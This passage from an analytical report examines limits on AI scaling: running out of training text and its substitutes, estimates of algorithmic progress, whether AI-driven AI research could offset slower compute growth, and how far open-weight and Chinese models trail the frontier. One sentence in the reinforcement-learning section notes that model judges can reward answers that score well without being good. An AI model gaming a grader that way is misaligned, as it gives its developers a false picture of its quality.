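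The formula also overestimates the value of heavily repeated data, because its predicted loss never rises with more passes. In practice a model eventually overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that each extra pass does more harm than the one before, and that the harm is greater for larger models. Even so, they recommend larger models with fewer passes once compute is plentiful. With 500 million tokens and the same compute budget, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes clearly outperformed a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten.

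Sparse models overfit sooner than dense ones when training text is repeated. Jha and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion active parameters and found that repetition began to hurt sparse models at four passes through the text, compared with eight for dense models. The sparse models still performed better than the dense ones up to 16 passes but had lost that advantage by 32. The models that need the most text in Nesov's calculation are therefore the ones that can reuse it least. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced overfitting considerably, but no method matched the results from fresh text.

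All these experiments used datasets far smaller than those used to train frontier models. A commenter on Nesov's essay suspects that repetition works less well at frontier scale, because tens of trillions of tokens already contain the same ideas many times in different words. This is plausible, but no public experiment has tested it.

### Using compute to save text

Kim and colleagues studied how good a model can get when text is limited but compute is not, using 200 million tokens of web text. They strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimate, by extrapolating, that the ordinary approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble of unlimited models of unlimited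 size. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83 percent of the benefit.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows that better settings and ensembling let extra compute keep improving results when training data is limited. On 100 million tokens, the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues reached its best loss of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and their fitted curve predicts that more compute would raise the loss. With the better settings and ensembling, the loss was 3.27 at the same compute and fell below 3.20 with ten times as much.

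If a fivefold saving held at the frontier, 40 trillion tokens would be as useful for training as 200 trillion, before counting other substitutes. That is far from certain, because the saving was measured on 200 million tokens, 1/200,000 of Llama 4 Scout's dataset. The Stanford group predicts, by extrapolating from its results, that the saving will persist with more data. It also tested the approach on mathematical text, where 4 billion tokens used this way gave better results than 73 billion used conventionally.

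### Text written by models

According to figures that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's systems were generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which comes to 36.5 trillion a year. Whether a new model learns anything from such text depends on how developers make and use it.

The best-supported method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites real web pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. But training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did notably worse.

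Their comparison slightly overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because their natural text was unfiltered and rewriting it also cleaned it up. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test, with filtered text and a baseline already tuned for repetition. Rephrasing then made the real text as useful as 1.48 times as much data, and the gains levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document. Inserting model-written explanations between the parts of each document, to make one very long document, raised the factor to 1.80. The model that wrote the synthetic text had been trained on far more than the experiment's 200 million tokens, so it may have passed on some of its own knowledge.

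One worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rephrased text but did see the predicted pattern with textbook-style mixtures. They tested only one round of training, and collapse is expected to build up over many. Evidence is also mixed on whether larger models can use a higher share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less, while *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 12.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 25 percent for a 6-billion-parameter one.

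Frontier developers seem to find synthetic text worthwhile anyway. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that OpenAI singled it out as a key innovation in developing GPT-5.

### Video, private records and tasks

Estimates of how much images and video could add to the training data vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and judged this too little to prevent a shortage. In 2024, Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might triple the available data. Its report *AI in 2030* put the possible increase at tenfold or more. These figures depend on how many tokens researchers assign to a picture, which is partly a matter of choice.

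What a model learns from each of those tokens matters more. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Aghajanyan and colleagues in which training on an even mix of text and some other kinds of data helped models learn each kind better. But Epoch AI notes that models still did worse on simple questions about pictures than on harder ones in text. Neither finding shows whether a trillion tokens of video can replace a trillion tokens of text in teaching a model to reason, so it would be unwise to count on it.

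Private text is plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Together with the indexed web, this would postpone a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. The researchers also think that much of this text is low-quality, and that training on private messages would gravely violate privacy and probably face legal challenges.

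Records of people working with AI could be much more useful for training per token. A coding assistant's logs, for example, can show what the user wanted, where the model went wrong and whether the final program ran. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually need to learn from interacting with the world to surpass human knowledge of it. But outsiders have no good measurements of how much these records improve frontier models. Logs also contain mistakes and a lot of the model's own writing, so they may share the weaknesses of synthetic text.

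Tasks built for reinforcement learning need the least human writing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and generated trillions of tokens of attempts at solving them. A shortage of text is unlikely to limit reinforcement learning in maths and programming, though how far it can go is uncertain for other reasons. Where no program can check the answers, developers can use another model as a judge, but this risks rewarding answers that score well without being good.

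### Who has the data

Any developer can collect public web text, so it has never given the leaders much advantage. When it runs out, the effect on competition will depend on which substitute matters most.

Rephrasing would help followers, because Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text, and open-weight models of that size exist. Followers can also train on a stronger rival's outputs. Anyone can repeat data, but ensembles and heavy rewriting need less text and more compute, which favours whoever has the most chips.

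Private records favour companies that already have many users. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Google owns YouTube, and the leading AI developers hold the logs of their own products. A new developer can't easily buy an equivalent. The advantage could grow over time, since a better model attracts more users and their records improve the next model. But additional records should bring diminishing returns. If they followed the same curve as ordinary text, a company with ten times as many would roughly halve the part of its loss that comes from limited data. Villalobos and colleagues point out that different companies control different platforms, so no single training run is likely to use all of this data. Private data would therefore protect a handful of large companies from newcomers without giving any one of them a monopoly.

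Developers can partly make up for having fewer users by paying for data, but ordinary prose is too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Checkable tasks would cost far less because a developer needs far fewer of them. If experts wrote problems at a hundredth of that typing speed, fifty million tokens would take about 570 years of work, or $114 million at $200,000 a year. A well-funded follower could afford that, and DeepSeek managed with a similar amount of human-produced material. But the price would rise as models learn to solve the easier problems and developers need specialists in medicine, law or engineering to write harder ones. A leader can spread that cost over many more paying customers than a newcomer can.

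## Will algorithms keep improving if compute growth slows?

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in compute after 2030. Past progress gives only limited reason to expect this, because much of the measured improvement in algorithms seems to have relied on compute growing at the same time. AI that does AI research might end this dependence, and by late 2026 it was already speeding up work at one leading developer.

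### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Most estimates include gains from better training data, because outsiders seldom know enough to separate them from gains from better algorithms.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. The first method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute over time, and fit a line through them. Few models qualify, so one unusual pair can distort the line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that saving recurred every month, the compute needed would fall 244 million-fold in a year. The second method is to fit a formula to many models at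 once, treating compute and release date as separate causes of performance. This usually assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher now at METR, has argued that correcting for this could cut the growth rate estimated in one of Ho's papers to as little as a ninth.

The older standard figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, effective compute grows about 2.8-fold a year on unchanged hardware.

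Later studies measure algorithmic progress in other ways. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) infers it from METR's time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the ECI, uses that index. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a different index of model quality. Among the more cautious studies, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) adds up the gains from particular innovations, and Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed.

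| Source | Improvement per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Algorithms alone, with fixed data and model size |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Known innovations in pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (range 2 to 37) | Length of software tasks |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 2 to 50) | Scores on many benchmarks |
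| MIRI | 60-fold | Catching up with a level others have reached |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. The lowest figure leaves out better data, which may be the largest source of progress. Ho finds it plausible that data matters this much, because the algorithms in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to explain a millionfold gain in efficiency. Progress of tenfold a year would imply a gain of that size over the almost six years between the two models. Most studies also capture gains from post-training poorly. Ho puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks.

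The highest figure includes compute savings available only to developers who have a stronger model to copy. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, but the teacher had to be trained first. MIRI's 60-fold is also a weighted average of very uneven results, and Epoch AI lists a median of 16-fold from the same work. Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. A figure nearer the middle of the table seems safer for frontier developers, who have no stronger model to copy.

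### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type that transformers replaced. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold.

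They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats to 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to compute budgets typical of 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's advice, whose gains depend on compute, account for 88 percent of the total.

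A difference in exponents produces this pattern. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. The factor by which the new method cuts the compute bill then grows as

C^(1 − a/b).

With a = 0.06 and b = 0.10, for example, a developer with 100 times as much compute gets a saving 6.3 times as large from the same invention. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress would have given a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have provided in the same time. So even a public innovation can help a large developer far more than a small one.

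If a developer uses the same mixture-of-experts design every year and keeps increasing compute, the design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. Some of the yearly "algorithmic progress" in the table therefore comes from growth in compute rather than new inventions, and it would stop if compute stopped growing.

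It is hard to say how much algorithmic progress depends on compute scale. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in the exponents change it a lot. The experiments also exclude reinforcement learning and better data. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The finding that progress depends on scale is more believable than the estimate of how much.

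### Finding better algorithms takes compute too

Researchers can't easily tell which ideas will work at full scale without trying them there. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A method that loses to its rivals in a small test could also beat them in a large one, but a researcher with few chips would discard it after the small test.

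*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the training runs that produced released models with each company's total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Research and development compute, about a year's spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
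| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released, so not all of it goes to testing ideas. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so their share of computation is somewhat lower than their share of spending. But the proportions are similar at three very different companies, and they mean that a freeze in compute budgets would limit the search for better algorithms as well as the training runs that use them.

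### A model of the slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker turn this dependence into a forecast. They assume that METR's time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C. They also assume that algorithms improve at a rate

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the return to more experiments, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k·E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E, in logarithmic terms. If the time horizon is also a power law in effective compute, and training and experiments keep their shares of the total, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Halve one and the other halves.

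The conclusion depends on the assumption that experiments are the only input to research. As stated in the paper, this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating rate on fixed hardware. Including human researchers as an input changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

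As a check, the authors compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The same straight line, on logarithmic scales, fitted both families well, although the largest models fell somewhat below it. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If the shortfall in the largest models is real, the delays grow, and even the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven.

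The dates are already out of date because time horizons have grown faster than the 2025 trend. The proportionality is more useful. Suppose frontier compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, and flat budgets then cut compute growth to 1.4-fold a year. Under this model, the doubling time for task length would rise from seven months to about 29. The table shows how long a 90-fold increase in effective compute, roughly enough to halve the reducible loss, would take under different assumptions about algorithms. Before the slowdown, it took 1.7 years.

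| After the slowdown, algorithms ... | Their improvement per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years for a 90-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop improving | None | 1.4-fold | 13 |
| slow in proportion to compute | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 7 |
| keep their old pace | 3.5-fold | 4.9-fold | 3 |
| improve twice as fast | 12-fold | 17-fold | 1.6 |

In the last row, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress more than makes up for the lost growth in compute. Human researchers would have little chance of achieving that doubling with budgets no longer rising.

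### AI that does AI research

Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. Developers have used software to write software for decades, so this kind of feedback loop is not new. Its effect depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

There is now evidence that the loop has some strength. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 model's strict proportionality between compute and progress. Whitfill worked on both studies. The model could still be right if compute for experiments grew unusually fast, but the simpler explanation is that research effort matters more than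 the model allows.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, with only early signs of important contributions made alone. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is. The result surprised close observers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

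Staff surveys give much higher estimates but deserve much less weight. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a speed-up for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the company. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR had already criticized a similar survey for its sample size and framing, and because people tend to judge these effects badly.

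The amount of code written can be a misleading measure of research progress. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If researchers had spent half their time on other work, and each result needed fixed amounts of both, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, a limit Thomas Kwa of METR mentions in an analysis. An eightfold rise therefore means that either researchers can replace some of that other work with more code, or much of the new code is worth little. A stricter measure also shows growth. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent to 8 percent in a year.

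The best direct test of AI working without people is less encouraging. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent.

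The gains from partial automation can also run out. If two steps each take half the compute in a training run and AI cuts one step's compute to zero, the run becomes twice as efficient, but further work on that step achieves nothing. Progress would therefore come in spurts, each ending when the steps AI can't improve use most of the compute.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues estimate when the loop would keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in staff or compute. The condition is

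r × e × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the return to research, or growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort, and e is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra ECI point. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points. They assume algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown threefold a year, so r is 1 and each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent.

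Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity by the spring of 2026. Even if that report is accurate, the gain is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. The authors expect the gain per point to rise because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

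The comfortable gap depends on r, whose value is uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grew threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 percent. On the reported figures, the loop would then already be strong enough. But Ho adds that if much of that tenfold progress came from scaling up compute, research effort accounts for less of it, so r is lower and the threshold goes back up. The fourfold gain is probably an exaggeration too. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

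However, algorithmic progress doesn't have to keep accelerating forever to make up for slower compute growth. If its pace doubled once and stayed at that level, developers would be in the last row of the table above.

### Are experiments still the bottleneck?

The main reason to doubt that AI researchers could keep up such a pace on flat budgets is that they need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Adding a thousand agents helps little if they are all waiting for the same cluster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth takes little compute away from experiments while the total is rising, but if the total is fixed, every chip running an agent is unavailable for experiments.

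More chips wouldn't remove the problem entirely. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that each step of an experiment has to wait for the one before it, and that a very large group of agents has to avoid duplicating work and combine its findings. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means for them to work in parallel. If those means improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion in technology is likely, but that its timing is much less certain than the usual models imply.

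Dependence on scale could be an even harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

with A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing. Even a perfect automated researcher would be stuck until someone bought more chips.

They also offer the best reply, which is that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would search for methods that suit it, much as university labs do now. Ho adds that better data may not need more compute in the same way, so AI could progress through better tasks for reinforcement learning. AI systems with good research judgement might also choose better experiments and need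 fewer of them. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

These replies are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they hold at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this and changed its mind several times during the assessment. Compute will also grow quickly over that period, so even a correct forecast would reveal little about research on a flat compute budget. No developer has published the cleanest experiment, which would give research agents a fixed number of chips for a year and see whether they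 keep improving the training of a large model.

### Forecasts

Most forecasts address when AI will be able to do the research rather than how much faster the research will then go. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that there is a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

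Forecasts of the speed-up are more cautious. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. Those figures look low now that one company has roughly doubled its pace in a year. Ho, who expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, still gave about a 15 percent chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within one year.

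According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own but that the pace could increase further. If Patel or Clark is even roughly right, AI will be doing most of this research before spending on compute levels off. Developers would then enter the slowdown with automated research labor, which the 2025 slowdown model leaves out, though this doesn't settle whether the leader's advantage would compound.

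## How far behind the frontier are other developers, and why?

For most of 2026, the best open-weight and Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the frontier, and somewhat further behind on tests the models' developers had never seen. Many of these developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. They stay this close because methods spread quickly and they can train on the outputs of stronger models. Late in the year, the US government restricted their access to chips and American developers restricted their access to model outputs, so the lag will probably grow in 2027.

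### Measured lags

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, some on the ECI and others on narrower tests. Two government bodies also run tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released in June. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the hacking skills of both models with those of closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

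| Published | Source | What it compared with the frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models on the ECI, 2023–2025 | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models on the ECI, January–May 2026 | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 in four fields | 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4–7 |
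| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models on furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6–7 |

The four-month figure comes from a test that is generous to open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher than the frontier model's, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, of about seven months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

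Developers release models at intervals, so any estimate of the lag is uncertain by a few months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). Kimi is five months behind if the lag is counted from Gemini, and more than eight if it is counted from GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each group of models and measure the distance between the lines.

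CAISI borrows its method from exam research. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A lag of eight months can make a large practical difference. CAISI estimates each model's ability by finding the values that best fit all the test results. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time.

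### Why the figures differ

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's, which the agency chose before it saw any results. Several older public tests can no longer separate the models. On three high-school mathematics contests, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored between 96 and 100 percent. But on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent.

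An analysis of 17 benchmarks shows the same pattern. It measured how long open-weight models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it, mostly in steps of five percentage points. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models on tasks very like the public questions, or fail to remove those questions from the training data. Another is that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud chips it controlled, reproduced one of the company's published results as a check, and still found an eight-month lag, so hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

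Followers also seem to be further behind on longer tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier in hacking even when it came out. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months therefore understates how far behind DeepSeek is on long attacks, although AISI gives those results less weight because it has fewer such tests.

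All these measurements describe the past, so they cannot show how long a follower will take to reach the leaders' current level. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, had not caught up with them. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, those American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 attempts, while Kimi K3 never did.

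Yet Kimi K3 also provided the best evidence that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages on Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. It trailed only those two models on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, concluded that China had caught up in frontier AI. The hacking results make his claim too broad, but Kimi K3 was clearly close to the frontier for some common uses.

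The lead had widened again by late November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that gap comes from tests newly added to the index, including one of how often models invent facts, on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

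Unreleased models hide some of the lag. If a leader's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, a follower four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind what the leader can build. Followers have unreleased models too, but a developer that publishes weights has less reason to hold its best work back for long. One exception is Z.ai, which delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Comparing internal models would be the best way to measure who can build frontier AI, but outsiders cannot do it.

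Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the gap had narrowed over two years to 4–8 months, and AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in 2026. The ECI lag rose from three months to four. These small changes are no larger than the differences between methods, so they are weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

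### Who builds near the frontier

Open-weight developers and Chinese developers overlap a lot but are not the same. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, while American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have published weights. According to Epoch AI, American developers built every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 until at least the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Open-weight models trailed by only three months on average over nearly the same period. One reason is that Meta's Llama models kept the open-weight lag short in 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers were much further behind. Since July 2024, Chinese open-weight models have trailed the frontier by nearly the same amount as open-weight models in general.

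The table shows recent models from seven developers, with their ECI scores as of late May 2026. It converts the gap in points to months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Approximate months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 |
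| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 |

The order of the top three is uncertain because the margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro includes the scores of the next two. By November Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index, but the same four American companies were still ahead of every Chinese one.

Four companies can build models within about four months of the frontier. If we include the three Chinese developers in the table and DeepSeek, eight developers are within about eight months, all in two countries. xAI is hard to place because it has plenty of chips but used them much less efficiently for Grok 4 than OpenAI did for GPT-5. The number of Chinese contenders has been rising, as CAISI noted when it tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025.

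Elsewhere, the best-known developer is Mistral in France. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, had about the same ECI score as OpenAI's o1-preview, which was then eight months old. That lag is no worse than the Chinese lag today, but one model from 2025 is weak evidence of where Mistral is now.

A world with four frontier developers is near the concentrated end of CFR's scale. Including developers eight months behind would move today's world closer to the middle, though the total would still be far short of dozens.

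### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Individual training runs differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, compared with GPT-5's 150.

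Some of that is simply what one would expect from waiting, since everyone's chips and methods improve. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor g each year, a lag of L years corresponds to a gap in effective compute of

g^L.

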